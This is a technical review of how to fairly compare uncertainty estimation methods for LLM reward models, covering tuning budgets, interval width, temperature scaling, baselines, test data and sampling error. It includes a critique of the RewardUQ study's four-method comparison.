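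Most preference datasets have too few annotators per pair for such tests. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead has Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model label each of 1,000 test pairs ten times. This is much cheaper than hiring ten people, but the resulting frequencies measure how much one model's judgements vary, which may differ from how much people disagree.

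## What must be held equal for a comparison to be fair?

The backbone, training data, tuning and interval width all affect a reward model's score on held-out pairs, so evaluators have to hold them equal before they can attribute a difference in scores to the uncertainty method.

### Training conditions

Every method should start from the same checkpoint of the same backbone. Otherwise, gains from better embeddings can be mistaken for gains from a better uncertainty method. The preference-tuned checkpoints in *RewardUQ* had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. If one paper tests a Bayesian head on such a checkpoint and another tests an ensemble on an ordinary language model, the earlier training could explain most of the difference between their results.

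The methods also need the same training pairs. This is easy to get wrong when only some methods, such as conformal ones, need held-out data. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) warns that a model trained with some data held out for validation is not directly comparable with one trained on the full set. The simplest solution is to withhold the same pairs from every method.

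An unequal tuning budget favours the method with the larger search. Suppose the true quality of settings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and validation always finds the best one tried. The best of 27 independent settings will be about 2.0 points above average and the best of 9 about 1.5, so the larger search adds about half a point even if the two methods are equally good. *RewardUQ* tried 27 settings each for head ensembles and dropout, and 9 each for LoRA ensembles and the Bayesian head.

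*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) compared tuning each ensemble member separately with tuning the ensemble as a whole, on image, graph, tabular and text classification. Tuning the whole ensemble generally matched or improved on tuning single members, most clearly when it was used to choose when to stop training or how to rescale the probabilities. These two choices take little extra compute. A grid search over other settings takes about K times as much compute for an ensemble of K members, because each setting requires a new ensemble.

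The number of posterior samples should match too, because an uncertainty computed from 8 samples has a typical error of about 27%, compared with 16% for 20 samples. Eight adapters may therefore look worse than 20 dropout masks just because there are fewer. Evaluators can check this by scoring dropout with eight masks.

Two methods can use the same number of samples, yet one can gain more from them than the other. Ashukha and colleagues measured each method by its "deep ensemble equivalent", the number of independently trained networks needed to match its performance. On image classification, averaging dozens of samples from many popular methods worked only as well as an ensemble of a few independently trained networks.

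Some methods, such as the Bayesian linear head, draw no samples, so evaluators should also match or report compute. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports training time and peak memory relative to one ordinary LoRA fine-tuning run. Its own method took 1.23 times as long to train and used almost the same peak memory. An ensemble needed three times the training time and peak memory, and dropout needed four times the training time. For reward models, the compute needed to score an answer matters too.

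### Interval width

The interval multiplier β can change a model's results without any change to the model. The table shows this for the earlier 1,000-pair example, which has a win rate of 90%. The row for β = 2 has the original counts, and the other rows have possible counts at other widths.

| β | Confident true rate | Confident false rate | Confident rankings that are wrong | Ranking score (α = 0.2) |
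|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6% | 7.0% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 68% | 3% | 4.2% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 45% | 1% | 2.2% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.16 |

*RewardUQ* uses β = 2 for head ensembles and β = 0.5 for the Bayesian head. That difference could give a single model two different scores, 0.45 and 0.66. Using one β for every method would not solve this, because the methods measure uncertainty on different scales.

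One remedy is to tune β separately for each method until all of them reach the same target on validation data, such as a confident false rate of 1%, and then compare their confident true rates. Suppose another model also has a win rate of 90%, and its default β gives a confident true rate of 60% and a confident false rate of 2.5%. Its ranking score is 0.56, well above the 0.45 in the table for β = 2. But if widening its intervals to reach a confident false rate of 1% cuts its confident true rate to 43%, it does slightly worse than the 45% of the model in the table.

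The target confident false rate should correspond to a reasonable number of errors. On 1,000 validation pairs, a rate of 1% is only ten errors, and chance alone would typically move that count by about three. The rate can also change on a different test set, so evaluators should report the rate measured there.

The other remedy is to use measures that don't depend on β. The AUROC for the model in the table is about 0.78, whichever row the evaluator chooses. But Ashukha and colleagues object to comparing models by their AUROC for detecting errors, because each model makes different errors, so the detection task differs between models.

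For example, suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 pairs. It is more uncertain about 50 of these than about any other pair, but its uncertainty separates the other 50 from the correctly ranked pairs no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.75. After more training, it ranks the 50 most uncertain pairs correctly but remains just as uncertain about them. The win rate rises from 90% to 95%, but the AUROC falls to 0.47.

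The accuracy–rejection curve avoids this problem. The extra training raises accuracy on all pairs by five points, but accuracy without the 50 most uncertain pairs is 94.7% both before and after. Ashukha and colleagues recommend discarding a fixed share of cases rather than all cases below a confidence level, because the number below a given level depends on how the model scales its probabilities.

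### Temperature scaling

The scale of the rewards affects the ECE in much the same way. Suppose a model scores one answer 1.1 higher than the other in every pair, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.75. If the higher-scored answer wins 75% of the time, the ECE is zero. Doubling every reward raises the predicted probability to 0.90 and the ECE to 0.15 but doesn't change the rankings.

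Temperature scaling corrects the scale after training by dividing every reward gap by a positive number T, the temperature:

P(A beats B) = σ((a − b) / T)

The evaluator chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs. For the doubled rewards, this is T = 2, which brings the probability back to 0.75 and the ECE to zero.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularised temperature scaling. Most of the image and text classifiers it tested had an ECE between 4% and 10% before scaling. A single temperature usually worked at least as well as more complicated corrections, and for one image classifier it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues also explain that a network becomes overconfident because, once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by making its predictions more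 extreme. A reward model can do the same by scaling up its rewards, so its ECE before temperature scaling depends partly on when training stops.

Fitting T is usually easy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that there is a single best value if the model makes at least one error on the held-out data. If it makes none, as could happen with a small set of easy pairs, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the model's predictions approach complete certainty. As one safeguard, they suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can never make the model more confident.

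*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes choosing the temperature T to minimise the ECE instead of the log loss, but this can fail badly on preference data. A very high T pushes every prediction close to one half, which makes the ECE zero if the number of equal-width bins is odd, such as the 15 that Guo and colleagues used.

The uncertainty u is in the same units as the reward, so it should be divided by T too. This doesn't change which intervals overlap, because the gaps and widths scale by the same factor. The confident true and false rates therefore depend on β but not on T. The probability bounds, and so the EBCE, depend on both.

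An ensemble needs a temperature fitted to its combined prediction, even if each member is already calibrated. Suppose three members each give their favourite answer a probability of 0.8, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority's favourite is then right about 90% of the time, but the ensemble gives it an average probability of only about 0.70 (0.8 when all three members agree and 0.6 when they split two to one). The ensemble is therefore badly underconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite earlier work that found this effect in practice.

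Temperature scaling can change which method performs best. Ashukha and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, giving each ensemble member a differently cropped or flipped image worsened the log loss before scaling but improved it afterwards. Scaling also removed much of the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks. They conclude that log losses are comparable only when each method uses its best temperature.

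More recent tests on language models mostly support temperature scaling. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested whether six general-purpose models could identify unsafe content, and all six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half the items reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing any decision. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), a higher temperature lowered the ECE of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model but had less effect on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. AUROC stayed nearly the same for both.

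Temperature scaling doesn't always help. *C-LoRA* (2025), which tests Bayesian versions of LoRA, reports a case in which scaling raised the ECE from 4.00% to 6.27%. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for one model's stated confidence on medical questions was about 48, which mapped confidences between 0.5 and 1 to a range from 0.50 to 0.62. This suggests that the original confidences were only weakly related to whether the answers were right.

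These experiments concern classification and question answering, not rewards learned from pairs, but the formula is the same. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies reward models that grade reasoning steps, already uses temperature scaling and isotonic regression as baselines. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function from scores to probabilities. Evaluators should report the ECE before and after scaling, as *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) does, so that readers can see how much of a method's advantage comes from the scale of its scores.

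### Baselines

The most important baseline is the reward margin of a single model, after temperature scaling. An uncertainty method that can't beat it has no practical advantage. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) shows why this baseline is needed. BatchEnsemble saves memory by having ensemble members share most of their weights. In the paper's tests, it closely matched a single model in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, so it gave little of the benefit expected from an ensemble.

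Reward-model ensembles may have the same problem. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), models fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle in the same region of the loss surface, which limits their diversity. The margin between the ensemble's mean rewards is also worth testing. If it detects errors as well as the members' disagreement does, averaging has improved the rewards, but the disagreement adds nothing.

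The other essential baseline is a larger single model that takes as much computation to run as the ensemble. For example, one model with 32 billion parameters takes about as much as eight separately fine-tuned models with 4 billion each. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that a larger single network could match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and its robustness to unfamiliar data, and that diversity among the ensemble's members did not meaningfully improve uncertainty estimates on such data.

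*Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) is more favourable to ensembles. It found that at large compute budgets, ensembles gave better uncertainty estimates for the compute they used than larger single models did. They were more efficient still when later members ran only on inputs where the extra computation was likely to matter. Ensembles therefore have to be compared with a larger model at the compute budget in question. Small heads on a shared backbone add so little compute that the fair comparison is with a single head on that backbone.

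### Test data

A comparison needs held-out pairs from the training distribution, to test whether the method learned its task, and pairs from elsewhere, to test whether its uncertainty rises on unfamiliar answers. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a test set of the second kind, with chat, reasoning and safety prompts that are meant to be challenging and unlike the training data. A temperature or β chosen on ordinary validation pairs may not suit this test set, since Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution.

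Many of RewardBench's labels also mean something different from ordinary preference labels. In some pairs, one answer is preferred for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. If human annotators choose the correct answer in 80% of pairs with a certain kind of bug, a model that predicts this rate exactly will give the correct answer a probability of 0.80. On a test set where the correct answer always wins, that model will look underconfident by 0.20, and an overconfident model may have a better ECE. Evaluators should therefore include contested pairs, ideally with several labels each.

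A preference-tuned checkpoint may also have seen some of the test pairs in earlier training. If a tenth of the test set has leaked and the model ranks all of it correctly, a true win rate of 85% will appear as 86.5%. The model will probably also be confident about the leaked pairs, which makes its uncertainty estimates look better than they are. Comparing methods on the same checkpoint reduces this problem, but comparing a preference-tuned checkpoint with a generic one does not. Evaluators can search the earlier training data for prompts that match or nearly match those in the test set, and repeat the analysis without the affected test pairs. They can also use a test set written after the checkpoint was trained.

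Newer benchmarks help with this. *RewardEval* uses newly collected human prompts instead of reusing prompts from existing evaluations. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench, and their scores correlate strongly with how well they work in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Harder tests also produce more errors with which to judge an uncertainty estimate. On 3,000 pairs, a model with 95% accuracy makes only 150 errors, while one with 75% accuracy makes 750.

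Calibration scores from RewardBench, which uses pairs of responses, may not be comparable with those from RewardBench 2, which uses sets of four. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated for pairs but not for the top choice, or the other way round.

### Sampling error

If RewardBench's roughly 3,000 pairs all count equally, a win rate of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 3,000), or 0.55 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about ±1.1 points. Averaging over categories usually increases the standard error, because small categories count as much as large ones. If four categories had 300, 500, 700 and 1,500 pairs, the standard error of their average would be 0.65 points.

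Testing both models on the same pairs makes differences easier to detect. Suppose one model has a win rate of 90% on 3,000 pairs and another has 91%. If the two results came from separate samples, the one-point difference would have a standard error of 0.76 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose both models were tested on the same pairs and disagree on only 90 of them, with the better model right on 60 and wrong on 30. A paired test uses only these 90 pairs. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the models were equally good, and the standard error of the difference falls to 0.32 points.

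The ECE also has sampling error. With 3,000 pairs instead of 1,000, the perfectly calibrated model in the earlier ten-bin example would have an ECE of about 0.013 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If a model is overconfident by 0.05 in every bin, its ECE has a standard error of about 0.007, so results of 0.050 and 0.060 from separate samples can't be reliably distinguished.

The bootstrap estimates the error of measures that have no simple error formula, such as the ranking score. The evaluator draws many random samples of the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the score on each. Hu used 2,000 samples. For preference data, both orders of a pair and all pairs that share a prompt should stay together in each sample, because they are not independent. Using the same samples for every method keeps the comparison paired.

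These calculations don't account for the randomness of training. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, even when the methods are equally good. With five runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Repeating an ensemble means retraining all its members, because using different subsets of the same members would understate the variation.

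### A protocol for comparing methods

1. Choose the backbones and starting checkpoints, and run every method on each of them. Include a single model with its reward margin and a larger model that matches the most expensive ensemble's cost.
2. Give all methods the same training pairs and withhold the same validation pairs. Check the test set for overlap with both the new training data and the checkpoint's earlier data.
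3. Set an equal tuning budget, measured in settings or in compute, and state which. Tune ensembles as a whole where this is affordable.
4. Train the chosen version of each method with at least five seeds. Match the number of posterior samples where methods use them.
5. For each trained model or ensemble, choose the temperature that minimises log loss on the validation pairs. Divide both rewards and uncertainties by it.
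6. Choose β for each method to reach the same confident false rate on the validation pairs.
7. Test on familiar pairs, unfamiliar pairs and contested pairs with several labels. Keep the temperature and β fixed, and report the three sets separately.
8. Report the win rate, the log loss, the ECE before and after scaling, the confident true and false rates, and the accuracy–rejection curve.
9. Compare methods on the same pairs, with bootstrap intervals that keep prompts together, and report the variation between seeds.
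10. Report training time, peak memory and the time needed to score an answer.

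## What did the side-by-side test of four methods find?

*RewardUQ* trained four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model on the same preference data and scored them on the same test pairs. No method did best in every case. The choice of backbone affected the results more than the choice of method, and backbones already trained as reward models gave better results than ordinary language models. A EurIPS workshop accepted the work in November 2025, and the full paper followed in February 2026. The paper reports its scores only in charts, and its text gives the direction of most effects but not their size.

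### Backbones, data and settings

Two of the methods, an ensemble of networks with hidden layers and a Bayesian linear head, train small heads on a frozen backbone. The other two, an ensemble of LoRA adapters and DPO with dropout, change how the backbone processes the text.

| Method | Reward samples per answer | β | Settings tried per backbone | Batch size | Largest generic backbone | Largest preference-tuned backbone |
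|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 heads | 2 | 27 | 64 | 32B | 8B |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters | Not stated | 9 | 16 | 4B | 4B |
| Dropout with DPO | 20 masks | 2 | 27 | 64 | 4B | 4B |
| Bayesian linear head | None needed | 0.5 | 9 | 64 | 32B | 8B |

The generic backbones are six Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The preference-tuned backbones are four Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which the company Skywork made by training Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as reward models. Each generic backbone with up to 8 billion parameters therefore has a preference-tuned counterpart of the same size.

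The ETH researchers tested the head ensemble and the Bayesian head on all ten backbones. They tested the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on the six backbones with at most 4 billion parameters, for a total of 32 combinations of method and backbone. They trained each combination on three datasets: about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, 77,000 from a Skywork dataset and 273,000 from the preference data for the Tulu 3 language model. They removed examples longer than 2,048 tokens and made one pass through each dataset.

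They chose the settings on UltraFeedback alone, applying the ranking score and the limits on ECE (0.05) and EBCE (0.01) to about 1,000 validation pairs. They used the same settings for the other two datasets, although a pass through the Tulu data takes more than four times as many training steps.

The final scores come from RewardBench, which has four categories. The researchers calculated the win rate, confident rates and calibration errors within each category, averaged each metric across categories, and computed the ranking score from the averages. This gives each category equal weight, but it raises the calibration error that appears by chance. Suppose the categories had 300, 500, 700 and 1,500 pairs. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.03, compared with 0.013 if all 3,000 pairs were pooled.

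### The order of the methods

The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback, so *RewardUQ* makes no firm recommendation. The two methods with a frozen backbone did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout when training started from a generic model, but they improved greatly when it started from a preference-tuned one.

"Most settings" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test compared all four methods in only 18 of the 30 settings (ten backbones on three datasets). In the other 12, it compared the Bayesian head only with the head ensemble, so it is unknown how the LoRA ensemble or dropout would have done on the larger backbones.

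Part of the Bayesian head's lead could also come from its smaller β, which the paper doesn't explain. Win rates don't depend on β, so they would show whether the Bayesian head ranks answers better, but the text doesn't identify the method with the highest win rate.

The Bayesian head's intervals also shrink as the dataset grows. The Tulu dataset has 4.4 times as many pairs as UltraFeedback, so if the pairs are otherwise similar, the uncertainty falls by a factor of about 2.1, which has the same effect as cutting β by about half. An ensemble's spread may not shrink by the same factor, so switching datasets can change the relative widths of the two methods' intervals and therefore how the methods rank by score.

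Tuning may explain the exception on UltraFeedback, where the head ensemble came out ahead. The researchers chose settings on that dataset, and the head ensemble had three times as many to choose from as the Bayesian head. Any advantage from the larger search should therefore be greatest there. Alternatively, UltraFeedback may suit heads with hidden layers. Tuning both methods on every dataset, with equal budgets, would tell these explanations apart.

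The learning-rate searches appear to have been too narrow. The head ensemble did best at the highest rate tested on nearly every backbone, as did dropout on all six of its backbones. The Bayesian head did best at 0.1, the highest rate tested, on all four preference-tuned backbones, and at 0.001, the lowest, on five of the six generic ones. Only the LoRA ensemble consistently did best at a rate in the middle of its range. Wider searches might have improved the other three methods by different amounts.

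This is a particular problem for the Bayesian head. Its loss has a single minimum, so training to convergence should give the same weights at any reasonable learning rate. If the rate matters this much, many of the runs probably stopped before converging. One pass through UltraFeedback in batches of 64 is only about 970 steps. The Laplace approximation assumes that training has found the best-fit weights, so its uncertainty estimates are only rough when training stops early.

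The LoRA ensemble had the advantage of training in batches of 16, which gave it about four times as many updates per pass as the other methods. But it had only eight members, so its uncertainty estimates were noisier. If the eight rewards for an answer happen to lie close together, the interval is too narrow, and an error can be classed as confident when it should be classed as uncertain.

### What a preference-tuned start adds

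Preference-tuned backbones consistently gave higher win rates and confident true rates than generic ones. This is the best-supported result in *RewardUQ*, because each comparison can hold the method and backbone size fixed, and the effect on the win rate can't be an artefact of β.

The effect should be strongest for frozen backbones, because training the head can't change the embeddings it receives. An ordinary language model's final embedding has to help predict the next token, and information about the quality of the whole answer may be hard to extract from it. A reward model's final embedding has to make good and bad answers easy to separate, because its original reward head is a single small layer. A new linear head on the same backbone only has to relearn that separation, which may be why the Bayesian head did so well when it started from a reward model.

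But the Skywork models differ from their generic counterparts in training data as well as in task. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the models on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People checked fewer than 500,000 of the pairs, and language models and earlier reward models filtered the rest.

The Skywork models were already accurate before *RewardUQ* put new heads on them. Liu and colleagues report these scores, in per cent, for the original models:

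| Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

They also trained ordinary reward models on one public dataset at a time. The model trained on UltraFeedback scored 85.0% on RewardBench, about the same as the smallest Skywork model. The two models may have different backbones, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests how much of the final accuracy can come from the earlier data. *RewardUQ*'s text doesn't compare its new heads with the original Skywork heads, so it's unclear whether retraining on one of the three datasets raised the win rate. If it lowered the win rate, a developer would do better to keep the original reward and use the new heads only for the uncertainty.

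The number of pairs alone doesn't explain the Skywork models' accuracy. In an earlier version of the project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered pairs to their starting data and saw almost no improvement. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Starting from a model tuned on poorly filtered preference data might therefore help much less than starting from a Skywork model did.

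*RewardUQ* contains some evidence that tuning the backbone helps even without extra data. Starting from a generic model, the LoRA ensemble scored higher than the frozen-backbone methods. It trained on the same pairs as they did but could also adapt the embedding. The methods did better still when they started from Skywork, though the LoRA ensemble and dropout depended on this less. So both the adaptation and the earlier data probably contribute.

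A direct test of why the Skywork start helps would first train a whole generic backbone as a reward model on the 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then freeze it and attach the uncertainty heads. Banerjee and colleagues already build their ensemble in these two steps. If the resulting model closed most of the gap to the Skywork start, the gain would come mainly from adapting the embedding, whereas if it closed little of the gap, the gain would come mainly from the extra data.

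### Overlap between old and new data

The training data for the Skywork models overlap with the data in *RewardUQ*. Liu and colleagues started from the Skywork dataset of about 80,000 pairs, which is also one of *RewardUQ*'s three training sets. They then drew on more than 40 public sources, which may well include UltraFeedback and the Tulu data.

If the backbone has already learned to separate a pair, the new head will fit that pair more easily than an unseen pair of the same difficulty. Training on such pairs can therefore make the head too confident. The same problem could affect the choice of settings if the Skywork models were trained on some of the UltraFeedback validation pairs.

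Leaked test pairs are a less likely explanation for the results because Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched the full text of the remaining pairs for shorter matches and found no real contamination.

The Bayesian head can also overestimate uncertainty, because its formula counts only the new training pairs. The 26 million earlier pairs improve the embedding but add nothing to the Hessian, so the head may report uncertainty about what the backbone has already learned. The true uncertainty could be higher or lower than the estimate, and the formula can't show which.

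It isn't obvious that starting from a preference-tuned model should help dropout, because DPO's implicit reward requires a model that predicts tokens. Skywork trained its models to output a single reward, and that training does nothing to preserve their ability to predict tokens. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers turned these reward models back into language models. Dropout may therefore depend less on the starting model partly because DPO is a poor match for the Skywork models.

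### Should earlier studies have used a different start?

*RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from better design choices, especially starting from a preference-tuned model. This is sensible advice for a developer who wants a good English-language reward model today, because the Skywork models are free to download and training a head on a frozen backbone takes little compute.

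It is less convincing as a criticism of earlier studies. Many of them appeared in 2023 and 2024, before Skywork-Reward-V2 existed. Some were also about how to learn preferences from as few labels as possible. Starting from a model already trained on 26 million pairs would change that problem, because the uncertainty method would only be used to choose the last few thousand labels. A method that works well at that stage may not be the best one for a model with almost no preference training.

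There may also be no suitable preference-tuned model for the task. More than 95% of Skywork's preference pairs are in English, and over 70% concern information seeking or coding. A developer who needs a reward model for medical advice in Swahili might gain much less from starting with the Skywork model than *RewardUQ* found on RewardBench.

The filtering could also make the Skywork start look better on RewardBench than it would on contested questions. In the automatic stage, Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked data, and with either another reward model or language-model judges. They rated about 74% of the pairs as low in controversy. Such filtering removes mistakes but can also remove real disagreement between people. Most RewardBench pairs have one clearly correct answer, so the benchmark wouldn't reveal that loss.

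### Why larger backbones gained less

Larger backbones generally had higher ranking scores, but the gains shrank as size increased. *RewardUQ* attributes the smaller gains to overconfidence in larger models. Its evidence is that, as models grow, the confident false rate falls more slowly than the confident true rate rises.

That pattern can occur without overconfidence. Suppose a larger backbone raises the confident true rate from 45% to 65% and lowers the confident false rate from 4% to 2%. The confident false rate changes by only a tenth as many points as the confident true rate, but it halves. The share of confident rankings that are wrong falls from 8.2% to 3.0%, so the larger model's confidence is more trustworthy.

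The calibration charts, which compare Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, don't support the explanation very well either. The smaller model's predictions cluster around one half, but its more certain predictions tend to be slightly overconfident. The paper reports this tendency for smaller models, not larger ones.

The ranking score may account for some of the effect, because it penalises confident errors more heavily as the win rate rises. A confident false rate of 4% lowers the score by 0.11 at a win rate of 80% and by 0.14 at 90%. A larger model can therefore lose more points for the same number of confident errors if its win rate is higher.

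RewardBench also leaves strong models little room to improve. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the original Skywork models' score by 0.3 points on RewardBench, but by 2.7 points on the harder RewardBench 2. These scores don't involve intervals, so overconfidence can't explain the difference between the two gains. Testing the four methods on RewardBench 2 might show a greater benefit from larger models.

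*RewardUQ*'s findings about which method suits which dataset could also change with the choice of benchmark. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently improve results elsewhere. When they tested datasets individually, UltraFeedback scored higher than the Tulu data on RewardBench (85.0% to 82.1%) but lower on RMB (68.2% to 72.4%), a benchmark covering 49 kinds of real-world task.

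The methods also weren't all tested on the same model sizes. Only the head ensemble and the Bayesian head were run on models above 4 billion parameters, and all the models above 8 billion were generic. The results therefore can't show whether starting from a preference-tuned model still helps at 32 billion parameters, or whether fine-tuning the backbone becomes more or less valuable as the backbone grows.

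### Calibration and the spike at 32 billion parameters

The methods differed less in calibration than in ranking score. The calibration charts cover two Qwen 3 models trained on UltraFeedback, and for both models every method had an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.01 on RewardBench. *RewardUQ* reports that the ECE was typically below 0.10 and the EBCE below 0.04 across all backbones and datasets. The project page gives the same limits for all configurations, without the word "typically".

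These limits are twice and four times as high as the ones used to choose the settings, so good calibration on UltraFeedback didn't guarantee equally good calibration on RewardBench. An EBCE of 0.04 can also be a poor result. A model with an ECE of 0.10 and no uncertainty estimate would have an EBCE of 0.05, so intervals that only reduce this to 0.04 have corrected little of the error.

The main exception was the head ensemble on the generic 32-billion-parameter backbone. Its EBCE rose sharply, and its ranking score was also poor. The ETH researchers suggest that larger models can overfit and become unstable.

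Overfitting is possible, but the number of weights in the heads doesn't explain why it would appear only at this size. Qwen 3's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models both produce embeddings of 5,120 numbers, so their heads have the same number of weights. The larger model's embeddings might still be easier to overfit for some other reason. The chosen settings also differed, since only the larger model used the centring penalty. The spike could also come from one unlucky training run, which only repeated runs could rule out.

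### Single runs and small differences

The paper mentions no repeated seeds and gives no error bars, so it's unclear how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the models again.

Even without any randomness in training, the size of the test set limits the precision of the scores. For example, a model with a win rate of 90%, a confident true rate of 45% and a confident false rate of 1% has a ranking score of 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.011 on 3,000 equally weighted test pairs. A gap of 0.01 between two methods could therefore easily be due to chance, although testing both on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise. Large and consistent effects, such as the benefit of the Skywork start for frozen backbones, are much less likely to be due to chance than the order of two methods with similar scores.

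The choice of settings is noisier still, because it relies on only about 1,000 validation pairs, where the same model's score would have a standard error of about 0.02. If several of the 27 settings for a head ensemble score within 0.02 of each other, which one is chosen depends partly on luck. This may be one reason the best penalties varied so much between backbones.

Some of these gaps would take little computation to fill. The models in *RewardUQ*'s released code return a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for each answer. Anyone who knows β can recover the uncertainty from the bounds and calculate the results for other values of β without retraining. The code also includes tuned settings for individual backbones, and small heads on frozen backbones take little computation to retrain with new seeds. Repeating the LoRA and dropout runs would take more.

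### Downstream training and later work

*RewardUQ* doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models. The ETH researchers left this out deliberately because reinforcement learning and DPO have many settings of their own, which could also cause differences in the final language model. They argue that finding reliable estimates in isolation gives researchers a better foundation than expensive tests of the whole process.

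Separating the two questions makes the results easier to interpret, but it relies heavily on the ranking score. The researchers acknowledge that the score's trade-offs may not match what matters in practice. They call for tests with more methods, model families, datasets and measures.

No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by December 2026. The project page links to a follow-up, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses upper and lower reward bounds to decide which answers to compare. For each prompt, a pool of language models writes several answers, and the reward model estimates bounds for each one. A selection rule picks two answers for annotation, and the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far before the next batch. The follow-up compares several selection rules, both for training reward models and for tuning language models on the resulting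 data. It tests how to use the bounds and does not confirm the ranking of the four methods in *RewardUQ*.

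## Do comparisons with other methods and data agree?

Three other studies from 2026 test methods related to those in *RewardUQ*, though none repeats its experiment. The first predicts numerical ratings of answers. The second learns rewards for simulated robots from a few dozen comparisons, and the third measures the calibration of ordinary reward models on a public leaderboard. Their most consistent result, also found in older studies, is that ensembles usually beat dropout. They provide much less evidence on how Bayesian and conformal methods compare.

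### Predicting ratings on the most certain half

Pan and colleagues compared UARM, their conformal quantile method, with 12 other methods on three datasets. The methods predicted helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall score in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. All of them started from the same preference-tuned Llama 3 reward model.

Each method ranked the test answers by its own uncertainty estimates, and the researchers scored its predictions on the half it was most certain about. Their main measure is

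R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true ratings)

with both quantities calculated within that half. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always predicting the half's average rating gives 0. These are some of the results on UltraFeedback:

| Method | R² | Mean squared error | Implied variance of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.563 | 1.481 | 3.39 |
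| Dropout | 0.607 | 0.949 | 2.41 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.632 | 0.473 | 1.29 |
| Evidential regression | 0.663 | 0.403 | 1.20 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.710 | 0.491 | 1.69 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.609 | 1.345 | 3.44 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.623 | 0.406 | 1.08 |
| Clear | 0.770 | 0.432 | 1.88 |
| UARM | 0.794 | 0.383 | 1.86 |

UARM came first on all three datasets, with an R² of 0.543 on HelpSteer and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.527 and 0.955 for the best baselines. The baselines included a packed ensemble, which fits several small networks inside one larger network, and evidential regression, which trains a single network to predict a distribution over the mean and variance of the rating. Clear, the best of the baselines, combines estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

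The last column of the table follows from the other two and shows how different the selected halves are. The deep ensemble has half the squared error of dropout, but its R² is only 0.025 higher, because the ensemble selected answers with much more similar ratings, which are easier to predict. Such a selection improves squared error but worsens R², which is why evidential regression comes second by squared error but only eighth by R².

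Both measures reflect the accuracy of a method's predictions as well as the quality of its uncertainty estimates. A method can score well because it predicts ratings better overall or because its uncertainty estimates identify which predictions are more accurate. Reporting each method's error on the whole test set as well as on its selected half would help to separate these explanations.

The test is also a poor measure of the conformal step's effect. Conformalised quantile regression adjusts every interval by the same amount, which can't change the order of their widths or the half it selects. UARM's advantage over it therefore probably comes mostly from how UARM estimates quantiles and builds intervals from them. Split conformal prediction, in its simplest form, gives every answer an interval of equal width and so can't rank answers, which may be why its scores are close to those of a random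 half.

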